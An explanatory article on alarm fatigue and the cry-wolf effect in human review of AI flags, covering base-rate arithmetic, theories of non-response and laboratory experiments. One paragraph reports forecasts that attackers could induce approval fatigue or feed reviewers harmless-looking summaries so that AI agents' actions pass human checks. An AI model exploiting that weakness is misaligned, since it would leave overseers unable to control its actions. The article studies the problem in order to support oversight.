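# Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect when AI flags cases for human review

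## What an AI flag is and why most flags can be false

Alarm fatigue is a weaker or slower response to warnings that develops when people receive a great many of them. The cry-wolf effect is a similar change in response that occurs because people know or have experienced that many of the warnings are false. Psychologists and engineers have studied both for decades in hospitals, cockpits, control rooms and computer security. Both matter for artificial intelligence because many AI systems now also rely on a person to decide what happens next when software picks out a case or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with some independence) stops to ask permission. A flag is any warning, escalation or permission request by which software passes a case to a person.

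On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert, a system that searches images from school security cameras for guns, flagged a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been holding a packet of crisps, according to the BBC's *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and that by 7:06 trained reviewers had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. Under the district's procedure, that should have ended the matter. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. Officers pointed guns at the boy and handcuffed him.

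Maryland's inspector general for education later looked into what happened between the cancellation and the call. The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video, paused it to enlarge the image, and only afterwards noticed the cancellation. Fifteen people had received the alert.

A flag leads to an outcome in five steps: it appears, then someone notices it, opens it, judges it and acts on it. The reviewers at Kenwood went through all five steps in about two minutes. The principal noticed and opened the same flag, then acted without the one piece of information that would have settled the question.

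A flag can also fail after long and careful review. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI employees flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen staff debated whether to tell the police, decided that the activity did not meet the company's criteria for an imminent threat, and banned the account. Months later, the account's holder became the suspect in a mass shooting in Canada. Staff had not overlooked the flag, so any error lay in their judgement or in the criteria, and a shorter queue or a louder alert would not have fixed it.

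### Alarms, queues and permission prompts

How a flag reaches a person partly determines where it is most likely to fail. An alarm interrupts staff, so they can hardly avoid hearing it, but they can start ignoring it. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety site, cites a hospital where the monitors on 66 intensive-care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in one month.

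A warning in a review queue waits until someone gets to it. Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, work largely from such queues. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines an "uninvestigated rate" for these centres, the share of alerts on which no analyst ever reaches a decision. A team can therefore miss an attack even if no analyst makes a wrong judgement.

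A permission prompt blocks an action until a person answers. For example, an AI agent stops before running a command or sending an email, and the person approves or rejects the step. Some medication warnings in hospital ordering software work much like this, because the doctor has to click past them to continue. The person can hardly miss such a prompt but can misjudge it, because "yes" is the quickest way to carry on. These kinds of flag overlap in practice. The Kenwood alert was both an item for review at the district's central office and a text message on the principal's phone.

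Anthropic and Perplexity, responding to a US government consultation on the security of AI agents, each identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. As users get used to confirmation prompts, they approve them without scrutiny, and the prompts stop working as a check. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause approval fatigue deliberately, or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. In May 2026, scientists, companies and officials discussed the oversight of agents at a meeting in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research. Much of this is expert opinion and forecast, and it does not measure how often people approve what they should refuse.

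### The base-rate arithmetic

Four quantities describe how a detector performs on a stream of cases. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the problem. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision, which alarm researchers call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are true.

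Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases are bad, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 bad cases and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The reviewer therefore receives 585 flags, of which 90 are true, so the precision (the share of flags that are true) is about 15%. If only 10 of the 10,000 cases were bad, the same detector would flag 9 of them and about 500 harmless ones, and precision would fall to about 2%.

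| | 100 bad cases in 10,000 | 10 bad cases in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 90 | 9 |
| False flags | 495 | about 500 |
| Bad cases missed | 10 | 1 |
| Precision | about 15% | about 2% |

Nothing about the detector has changed. The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that a case is bad by 18, the ratio of its 90% detection rate to its 5% false-alarm rate, whatever the odds were beforehand. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, and odds of 1 to 999 become 18 to 999. A flag is strong evidence in both streams, but bad cases are so rare in the second that a flagged case is still very probably harmless.

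Higher sensitivity does not help much. Catching all 100 bad cases would raise precision only from 15% to 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 27%. For half the flags to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% in the first stream and 0.09% in the second.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains why most alarms in computer security can be false when intrusions are rare. Its first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The second example is a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even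 if a detector catches every one of those records, it can wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms are to be true. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are true.

Axelsson assumed his base rate, but later figures from working systems also show that few alerts point to real threats. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large security operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. The Baltimore Banner reported that staff in Baltimore County had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% of them warranted telling the police.

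Most flags can be false partly because of where the threshold is set. A lower threshold catches more of the bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. When a missed case does far more harm than a needless review, a low threshold is reasonable, even though it lowers precision. Fear of blame can also lead to more false flags. According to a commentary cited by PSNet, makers of medical software hesitate to remove alerts because a court might hold them liable for harm that the missing alert might have prevented.

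The term "false-alarm rate" is easily confused with the share of flags that are false. In the worked example, the detector flags 5% of harmless cases, so its false-alarm rate is 5%, yet 85% of its flags are false. Axelsson defines the term as a share of harmless events but in one passage writes of a 50% false-alarm rate where only a share of alarms would make sense. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, reason that operators can learn a detector's precision more or less accurately from experience, but not its sensitivity or false-alarm rate. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that a detector clears 95% of harmless cases, even though reviewers find that most of its flags are false.

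### False flags and flags that need no action

A flag can be accurate and still require no action. The 2022 review *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* distinguishes three kinds of hospital alarm: false alarms, whose cause does not correspond to reality; alarms that are technically correct but clinically irrelevant; and actionable alarms, which are correct and require someone to act. For example, an alarm set off by a nurse moving the patient is false, while one set off by a real but brief dip in blood oxygen that recovers unaided is true but non-actionable.

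Published figures often combine false alarms with accurate but unimportant ones. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*, for instance, cites studies in which up to 99% of alarms were "either non-actionable or false". An engineer trying to improve such a system would need to know how many alarms are of each kind, because a better sensor removes only the false ones.

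Researchers also disagree on what counts as action. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* counts alarms as actionable even if they only warrant a clinician's input or a conversation with a colleague or the patient. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* requires an intervention against physiological deterioration within a certain time, and does not count assessing the patient or changing the alarm's limits. If a nurse responds to an alarm by checking the patient and finds nothing wrong, the alarm could be actionable under the first definition but not the second. Hospitals that use different definitions could therefore report quite different precision, even with identical monitors.

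The same difficulty is greater with permission prompts. If an agent asks whether it may delete a temporary copy of a file, the prompt is accurate, because the agent is about to delete something, but the right answer is yes. For a safety estimate, the useful measure of precision is the share of prompts to which a well-informed person would answer no or ask for a change. That share may be tiny for a cautious agent doing routine work.

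### Telling the cry-wolf effect from alarm fatigue

The cry-wolf effect depends on alarms being false, whereas alarm fatigue depends on exposure to many alarms, whether false or merely unimportant. This distinction is workable, but much of the literature does not keep to it. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* reports that the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses defines alarm fatigue as sensory overload from excessive alarm signals, leading to desensitisation and missed alarms. PSNet's account begins with the large number of alerts and adds that most are inconsequential. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review that sought a common definition, reports that this was difficult because many publications described the term only loosely or not at all.

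Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found the same gap when they looked for ways to measure alert fatigue. Of 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians, only one gave an operational definition, meaning a criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts. This is a poor measure because it infers fatigue from its supposed cause. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

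They also describe a pattern that might distinguish fatigue from misjudgement. If clinicians were tired of alerts in general, they should dismiss all types at similar rates. In one study the rates differed by type, and drug interaction warnings had the most inappropriate dismissals but not the most dismissals overall. Ray and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have underrated those warnings, in which case showing the severity more clearly could help more than reducing the number of warnings.

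Higher precision should reduce the cry-wolf effect, while reducing fatigue from volume may require removing even true flags. The two effects are hard to separate in ordinary working conditions because a lower threshold usually produces both more flags and a larger share of false ones.

### What "a person reviews every flag" can mean

A reviewer overrides a flag by dismissing it or proceeding despite it, whether rightly or wrongly. PSNet describes a harmful override in which a hospital doctor prescribed far too much phenytoin and overrode the record system's dose alert, and the patient suffered temporary poisoning. But a high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are doing a bad job. In the first worked example, a perfect reviewer would override 495 of 585 flags, or 85%. The worry is an override culture, in which shared habits and incentives lead reviewers to routinely dismiss good and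 bad flags alike.

Reliability engineers express such failures as a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion, and adjust it for performance-shaping factors such as workload. A safety argument that includes the claim "a person reviews every flag" needs an estimate of the probability that the reviewer will act correctly.

The relevant measure of a reviewer's performance is the probability of correct action when a flag is true. Where a mistaken response can do harm, as it did at Kenwood, the probability of a wrong response to a false flag matters too. Overall accuracy is misleading because a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 85% of the time in the first example and 98% in the second, yet would miss every true flag.

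Suppose a detector flags 90% of bad cases, and a reviewer must then notice each flag, open it, judge it correctly and act on it. If the reviewer completes each step 95% of the time, given success at the previous one, they act correctly on about 81% of true flags. The detector and reviewer together then stop about 73% of bad cases. The 95% is invented, and it may well be too high for a reviewer who has learnt that only one flag in fifty is true.

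## Explanations of why people stop responding to alarms

A reviewer who has learnt that only one flag in fifty is true may leave the next one unopened because they have decided it isn't worth checking, lost faith in the detector, stopped noticing the flags, or run out of time. The response rate alone doesn't show which of these reasons applies, and they call for different remedies. For example, making the detector more precise would do little for a reviewer who no longer notices its flags, while one who has correctly judged that the flags aren't worth checking would gain little from rest.

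### Weighing the cost of a response

Perhaps people ignore alarms simply because responding does not pay. Let B be the net benefit of responding to a true alarm instead of ignoring it, and C the cost of responding to a false one. If a share p of alarms are true, each response gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Responding pays on average only if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

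precision > C ÷ (B + C)

The formula comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that Pauker and Kassirer devised for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. In that version, B is a sick patient's gain from treatment, and C is the harm treatment does to a healthy one. If the gain is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%.

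Suppose an organisation gains 100 units when a reviewer responds to a true flag and loses 1 unit of working time when the reviewer responds to a false one. Responding is worthwhile for the organisation if the chance that a flag is true is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. The reviewer spends the same unit of effort but bears little of the loss if a bad case gets through, so their own net benefit from responding to a true flag might be only 3 units. Responding is then worthwhile for the reviewer only if the chance is above 1 ÷ 4, or 25%.

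When precision is between 1% and 25%, the reviewer's interests conflict with the organisation's. In the earlier worked example, about 15% of flags were true, so responding to a flag would on average gain the organisation about 14.5 units but leave the reviewer about 0.4 units worse off. A reviewer who ignores these flags is acting sensibly in their own interest but seriously harming the organisation.

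Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, makes a related argument about computer users who ignore security advice. Users have to make the effort, but banks absorb most of the losses from online fraud. In Herley's example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. The average user loses six minutes a year, so even advice that prevented the attack completely would be worth following only if it took less than a second a day. As far as Herley could determine, every warning that users saw about a website's security certificate was false, and users have no reason to respond to warnings with zero precision.

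Herley argues that much security advice takes more effort to follow than the losses it prevents are worth, even when everybody's losses are counted, so users who ignore it are not putting their own convenience ahead of the common good. The same may not be true of a reviewer, who could have good reason to ignore a warning even if the organisation should want them to respond.

The calculation changes when the reviewer can check a flag before acting on it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's paper on diagnostic tests, derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should do nothing if the probability is below the lower threshold, test first if it is between the two, and treat at once if it is above the upper one. Suppose our reviewer can settle whether a flag is true by opening a file, and the effort counts as a loss of 0.2 units.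 Opening the file is better than ignoring the flag once precision passes about 7% (0.2 ÷ 3), and better than acting unchecked until precision reaches 80%. At a precision of 15%, a reviewer who would not act on an unchecked flag therefore has good reason to open the file. Making checks easier could bring a reviewer back to the queue even if the detector got no better.

If people weigh the consequences in this way and cannot check whether an alarm is correct, they should respond to every alarm while precision is above their threshold and to none once it falls below. Alarm researchers call this pattern extreme responding. A change in the stakes should also change their responses, even if precision stays the same. Someone who knows the precision in advance should behave this way from the first alarm, without having experienced any false ones.

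In practice, people probably make this calculation only roughly. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Ambuehl and Li in which participants reacted too weakly to differences in a signal's accuracy but placed extra value on signals that were completely certain. In another experiment it cites, by Xu, participants did not fully distinguish false-positive from false-negative rates. A reviewer with similar habits might hardly notice an improvement in precision from 10% to 20%, even if it made the flags worth responding to.

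### Responding in proportion to the odds

Probability matching means responding to about the same share of alarms as are true. A person who believes that 80% of alarms are true responds to roughly 80% of them. If the person cannot tell true alarms from false ones and both kinds of error are equally harmful, this yields fewer correct decisions than all-or-none responding, though it can look like a fair compromise.

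At a precision of 80%, someone who responds to every alarm is right 80% of the time. Someone who matches, responding to 80% of alarms, responds to a true alarm 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and ignores a false one 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they are right only 68% of the time. At precision p, matching gives p² + (1 − p)² correct decisions, while the better all-or-none strategy gives p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Matching does equally well only when precision is 0, 50% or 100%. Manzey and colleagues point out that a person without further information has no basis for choosing which alarms to answer, and so cannot beat the all-or-none score.

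The ranking can change when one kind of error is worse than the other. Take the organisation with B = 100 and C = 1, and the stream of 585 flags of which 90 are true. Responding to every flag would gain it about 8,500 units. A reviewer who matched their response rate to the share of true flags would answer about 15% of the flags at random and gain it about 15% of that amount, or 1,300 units. This is still better for the organisation than a reviewer with a 25% threshold, who would ignore every flag and gain it nothing.

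Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people match because they are reluctant to ignore alarms altogether, so they settle for answering some of them while they get on with their other work. People may also match because they look for patterns in what is really a random sequence, and answer the alarms that seem due to be true.

The probability-matching theory predicts that responses will fall gradually as precision falls, with no sudden drop at a threshold, and that the stakes will matter little. Group averages are a poor test of this. If 30% of alarms are true, ten people who each answer three alarms in ten produce the same average as three people who answer every alarm and seven who answer none. Manzey and colleagues found that averages that had at first looked like matching came from people using a mixture of strategies, so a proper test has to follow individuals.

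An explanation also has to establish whether people are choosing at random which flags to answer. A perfect reviewer would answer 15% of the 585 flags, and so would someone who matched their response rate to the share of true flags but chose blindly. Only the perfect reviewer would answer true flags more often than false ones.

### Losing trust in the source

A person can weigh costs or match probabilities knowing only an alarm's stated precision. A third explanation relies mainly on experience. *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984), a book on the psychology of false alarms, studies what happens to a warning's credibility when the threat it announces does not arrive. The next warning then causes less fear and less protective action. Because this effect depends on memory, a new colleague who has not experienced the false alarms should still respond at full strength.

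Fear and protective action need not decline together. In Breznitz's experiments, participants received a series of warnings before an electric shock and had about three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz used this pattern to design a further experiment that put people under time pressure, to try to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour. If people keep taking precautions after they stop being afraid, a survey of how worried they feel would overstate the loss of response.

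Nautilus reports that a warning siren in Carnation, Washington, had repeatedly sounded without cause. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on higher ground and waited for residents, but, in his words, "nobody's coming up". One resident told the magazine that if the siren went off again, she would probably feel a rush of panic but would wait to find out whether it was real. She still feared the alarm but no longer trusted it enough to act on it immediately. Waiting would be sensible only if she could check before the water arrived.

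People can also distrust alarms more than the facts justify. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) puts prices on Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each give up an hour's work at $10 lose $60 in total, and a wolf that kills three sheep at $200 each costs the village $600. The villagers should therefore turn out whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. This matches the threshold C ÷ (B + C), where C is the $60 cost of turning out and B is the net benefit of saving the sheep, $600 less that $60. They should tolerate nine false alarms for every true one, but in the story they stay at home after two or three.

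By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate an unknown frequency from a few cases, the villagers gave up on the boy too early. The rule adds one to the number of true alarms and two to the total, so after three false alarms and no true ones, it puts his precision at one in five, twice the villagers' threshold. The estimate would not fall to 10% until the eighth false alarm. But if the villagers had concluded that the boy was lying for fun, they had learnt something about his motives that a count of alarms leaves out.

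People may rely on trust instead of making such calculations. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* that trust guides how people use automation when its complexity or an unexpected situation makes a full understanding impractical. Most reviewers of AI flags are in that position because they cannot inspect how the detector produced a flag.

Models of trust often give recent events extra weight. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, a study of flood warnings, models the public's trust as depending on the recent successes and failures of forecasts. One way to test this idea in case review would be to give two reviewers twenty flags each, five of them true, with the true flags first for one reviewer and last for the other. If trust depends on recent events, the reviewer who saw the true flags first should finish more distrustful, whereas reviewers who were simply estimating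 a fixed precision would reach the same figure in either order.

A survey of people in the south-eastern United States casts some doubt on the whole account. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that neither the actual share of false tornado warnings in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents' beliefs about the share of false warnings did not correlate with the actual share, and those who thought it higher were more likely to protect themselves. One possible reason is that people cannot learn distrust from false alarms they do not recognise as false. A family that shelters and emerges unharmed may never find out whether a tornado touched down a few miles away. Reviewers who never learn the outcomes of their cases may likewise be slow to lose trust in a detector, and slow to regain it after the detector improves.

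If distrust does develop, it affects when the sender should issue warnings. Roulston and Smith assume that the public complies less readily when the forecaster warns at lower probabilities. In their simplest model, where protective action costs very little compared with the possible loss, the best policy is to warn only when the probability of bad weather exceeds about 58%. With perfect compliance, the forecaster should warn at almost any probability. The 58% figure depends entirely on the assumed compliance curve, and Roulston and Smith say the real one is poorly understood. In a more general version of the model, where high-probability forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the warning threshold cuts the expected cost by less than 5%.

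### Getting used to the signal

Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus. People who move next to a railway stop noticing the trains, even though they still know the trains are real. Habituation predicts that people will respond less to a familiar tone or pop-up even if every alarm is true, which none of the explanations based on precision predicts.

Habituation probably affects an earlier step in handling a flag than distrust does. A distrustful reviewer notices the flag and discounts it, whereas a habituated one may not take it in, or may click it away before reading it. Asking reviewers afterwards to recall the last few flags could help distinguish the two, because those who read the flags and disbelieved them should remember more.

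Habituation has two other characteristic signs. The response usually recovers, at least partly, after a period without the stimulus, and it tends to recover when the stimulus changes. A new sound or layout should therefore revive a habituated person's response for a while, even if the new alarm is no more precise than the old one. It should have little effect on someone who has decided that the detector is unreliable, unless they think the detector was fixed as well.

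Habituation is hard to isolate outside a laboratory because true, important alarms normally have consequences. A nurse who responds to an alarm and finds a patient in trouble has a new reason to respond to the next one. The clearest prediction of habituation, that people respond less even when all alarms are true, therefore concerns a situation that hardly exists in hospitals. Routine permission prompts from an AI agent come closer, because they are nearly always accurate and approving them has no memorable consequences.

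### Running out of attention

People can also fail to respond because they have too much else to do. A reviewer who needs four minutes per flag can handle 120 flags in an eight-hour day. If 585 arrive, 90 of them true, the reviewer will open about a fifth of them and, taking them in no particular order, reach about 18 of the true ones. If half as many arrive with the same precision, the reviewer will open about two fifths. Neither the detector's precision nor the reviewer's opinion of the detector affects the share opened.

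People can also run short of attention long before their working day is full. An alarm usually interrupts someone who is already doing something and must decide when to break off. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe examined this problem for pilots who have to fly an aircraft while watching for other traffic. They reasoned that a more sensitive alert would miss fewer conflicts, so pilots could look at the traffic display less often while the alert was silent, but it would also interrupt them more. The net effect could help or harm their flying.

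Limited attention overlaps with rational choice, because time becomes more valuable as it runs short. Herley writes that people have an "effort budget" for security, which the volume of advice uses up. After that, they can take on a new precaution only by dropping an old one. A shortage of time could affect the reviewer with B = 3 and C = 1 in a similar way. Their gain of 3 is a benefit of 4 minus 1 for the time spent on the flag. If a busy day doubles the value of that time, C rises to 2 and B falls to 2, so the threshold rises from 25% to 50%. A reviewer who answered flags at a precision of 40% on a quiet day would then have reason to ignore them, even though the detector's performance had not changed.

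A reviewer who responds less as volume rises may be overwhelmed or may be deliberately choosing which flags to drop. To help distinguish the two, a manager could check whether the reviewer still answers the flags with the highest stakes. A reviewer who is choosing should still answer those, while an overloaded reviewer who works through the queue in order of arrival will miss important and trivial flags alike.

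### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

All these explanations concern what people do when an alarm sounds, but a warning system also affects what they do when it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting as the alarm advises when it sounds, from reliance, which is leaving a process unchecked while the alarm is silent.

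When a cockpit light warns of ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail, the pilot needs to know how likely it is that the warning is correct. That probability is the light's precision, so compliance should depend on precision. When the light is off, the pilot needs to know how likely it is that ice has formed without triggering it. That depends on how often the system misses ice, so reliance should depend on misses. False alarms don't directly affect the jud­gement about an unlit light, and misses don't directly affect the judgement about a lit one.

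In the earlier worked example, the detector left 9,415 cases unflagged, and 10 of them were bad, or about one in a thousand. If its false-alarm rate doubled from 5% to 10%, precision would fall from 15% to about 8%, but the risk in an unflagged case would still be about one in a thousand. A well-informed reviewer would have less reason to act on a flag but no new reason to search the unflagged cases.

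Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, state the resulting claim that trust in a system when it signals danger should not depend on trust in it when it signals safety. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, connect this claim to research on trust by treating the two as trust in signals and trust in non-signals. They add that trust can explain behavior only if people face a salient choice and take some risk by depending on the system.

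Mathematically, compliance (responding to alarms) and reliance (trusting the system when it raises no alarm) should be independent, but people may not treat them that way. Someone who has dealt with a hundred false alarms may conclude that the whole system is bad and start checking the cases it didn't flag too. Wiczorek and colleagues found that lower precision weakened reliance as well as compliance, while missed events left compliance unchanged.

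Even if compliance and reliance are separate in a person's mind, they tend to move in opposite directions when a designer adjusts a detector's threshold. A lower threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so compliance should fall and reliance should rise. Manzey and colleagues note that rarer problems have a similar effect, because a lower base rate reduces precision and makes silence a more reliable sign that nothing is wrong. In both cases, people have more reason to do nothing, whether or not the alarm is sounding.

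With AI systems, compliance and reliance may fall to different people. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases decides whether to comply, but someone else has already decided to rely on the detector by leaving the other cases unexamined. A person supervising an AI agent makes both decisions. They decide whether to comply when the agent asks permission, and when they let it work unwatched, they are relying on it to ask.

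### Predictions that separate the explanations

The table shows how responses to alarms would change under each explanation if only one condition changed. The predictions are for cases where people cannot check whether an alarm is true before they respond.

| Explanation | Lower precision | Higher volume | Longer exposure | Rest break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational choice | No change until precision crosses the threshold, then a sudden stop | No change, unless time becomes more valuable | No change once people know the precision | No change |
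| Probability matching | Gradual fall, in line with precision | No change in the share answered | No change once people know the precision | No change |
| Learned distrust | Fall after people experience the false alarms | Faster fall, because false alarms accumulate sooner | Fall while false alarms continue to erode trust | Little change |
| Habituation | No change | Faster fall | Gradual fall, even if all alarms are true | At least partial recovery |
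| Limited attention | No change | Fall once demand exceeds capacity | No change, unless a backlog builds up or people tire | Recovery if people were tired, but the queue may grow |

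## Laboratory experiments that vary how often alarms are false

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set an alarm's precision directly and record how each person responds, which is hard to do in a working hospital or control room. In most of these experiments, participants work on a demanding main task, such as steering a cursor or doing sums, while alarms interrupt them. Answering an alarm takes time away from the main task, and participants usually earn points or money for doing well at both.

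### How often and how quickly people respond

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, aimed to show that the cry-wolf effect exists and to measure it. They gave 138 undergraduates two blocks of a task that demanded mental effort and good motor control, and interrupted it with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms ranged in urgency from a green light with a mild cockpit tone to a red light with an insistent one. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, while about 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

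This result favours probability matching over the theory that people weigh gains against losses, but an experiment that measured response speed favoured the second theory. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had participants keep up a tracking task and rewarded them for both accurate tracking and quick responses to warnings. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were immediate when precision was 39% or higher, with a clear shift to slow responses at 25%. At middling to low precision, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one. Getty and colleagues judged the participants' strategies "essentially optimal" for the rewards.

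A threshold would produce a sudden shift from fast to slow responses. People who doubt an alarm can answer it late instead of ignoring it, so a study that only counts responses could miss part of the cry-wolf effect.

Whether people can check an alarm may matter more than either of these experiments suggests. Bliss later reviewed a set of his own studies. According to Manzey and colleagues, he found that between 0% and 12% of participants responded in an all-or-none way when they could check whether alarms were true, compared with up to 52% when they could not.

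### Alarms that nobody could check

Manzey and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 256 students, at precisions from 10% to 90%. The students ran the control room of a simulated chemical plant. About six containers of product a minute passed a control station, where an automatic monitor showed a green light to indicate a good container or a red light to indicate a bad one. The students had five seconds to send each container for reworking or let it pass. During the task, they also had to do sums to order chemicals.

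In every condition, the monitor flagged 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers changed its precision only by varying the base rate of bad containers from 5% to 81%. As a result, lower precision came with fewer alarms, whereas at work it usually comes with more. There were about 42 alarms per 100 containers at 10% precision and about 72 at 90%. If students responded less at low precision, the volume of alarms could not be the reason.

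Each student first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw a table of the monitor's actual hits and errors. The buzzer stayed off in the blocks that counted. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so responding rather than ignoring an alarm gained four points if the alarm was true and lost four if it was false. Because B and C are equal, the threshold for responding is a precision of 50%, or slightly more if we include the time that responding takes away from doing the sums.

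In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second block, they answered about 16% of alarms at 10% precision and almost all at 70% and 90%, with a steep rise between 50% and 70%. At 50% and below, the average response rates resembled probability matching but came from the mixture of strategies mentioned earlier. The table shows how many students ignored at least 90% of alarms, answered at least 90%, or fell in between. The split among the lowest three levels is derived from the group sizes and statistical tests that Manzey and colleagues report.

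| Precision | Students | Ignored nearly all | Mixed | Answered nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% and 90% | 21 | 0 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 35 students who worked at a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored nearly every alarm, including four whose alarms were true half the time. This was a reasonable choice given the points on offer, because at 50% precision answering and ignoring earned the same on average, and ignoring left more time for the sums. Students at 50% or less completed more orders than those at 70% and 90%.

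The students with mixed strategies were not strictly matching either. They answered 20% of alarms at 10% precision, 47% at 30% and 66% at 50%, which is more than matching predicts at every level. The difference was statistically significant except at 30%, where the group had only five students and the test could have missed a real difference. A general reluctance to ignore alarms fits these students' responses better than matching does. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, observed the same reluctance. Participants only partly adjusted to how valid a warning was, and they kept responding to uninformative warnings through the end of the experiment. They found such warnings especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information they were judging.

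The differences between the precision levels also grew from the first block to the second, although the students already knew the monitor's error rates and received no new feedback. Learned distrust is an unlikely cause because the students weren't told which of the new alarms were false. Habituation should have reduced responses at high precision too, but those responses did not fall. The students were probably settling on a strategy. However, two blocks of about 13 minutes are a weak test of whether people get used to a signal over months.

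### What changes when people can check

In the other three experiments, the students could find out for certain whether an alarm was true before responding. To check, they had to open a menu, pick the container and wait for a heat image, and they could not do their sums in the meantime. Manzey and colleagues varied how long the check took and how busy the students were.

| Set-up | Students | Time per check | Other tasks | Most common response at 10% precision |
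|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 56 | None possible | One | Ignore |
| Quick check | 80 | About 8 seconds | One | Check |
| Slow check | 60 | About 14 seconds | One | Check |
| Quick check, busier | 60 | About 8 seconds | Two | Ignore |

When students could quickly check an alarm, the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Of the 32 students working at 10% or 30% precision, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second block, and none ignored nearly all of them. Checking was the most common response at every precision up to 70%. Students kept checking even at 10%, when they knew that each alarm was 90% likely to be false. Manzey and colleagues had expected them to ignore alarms at that level and to check most often at 50%, where they were least certain.

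The students were much more willing to risk reworking a good container than to risk missing a bad one. At 90% precision, the most common response was to send the container straight for reworking, although only four or five of the 16 students did so for nearly every alarm. The scoring penalized both mistakes equally, but the students evidently did not see them as equally bad. They may have been playing the part of plant operators, for whom a miss would be worse. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to accept a mistake made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

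Because they checked so much, the students made better decisions about alarms when the monitor was less precise. They handled 98% of alarms correctly at 10% precision, compared with 82% at 70%. But at 10% precision, even a student who ignored every alarm would have scored about 90%. The students made slightly less than one error per block at that precision, and each block contained only about four true alarms. If every error was a missed true alarm, they missed about a fifth of the true alarms.

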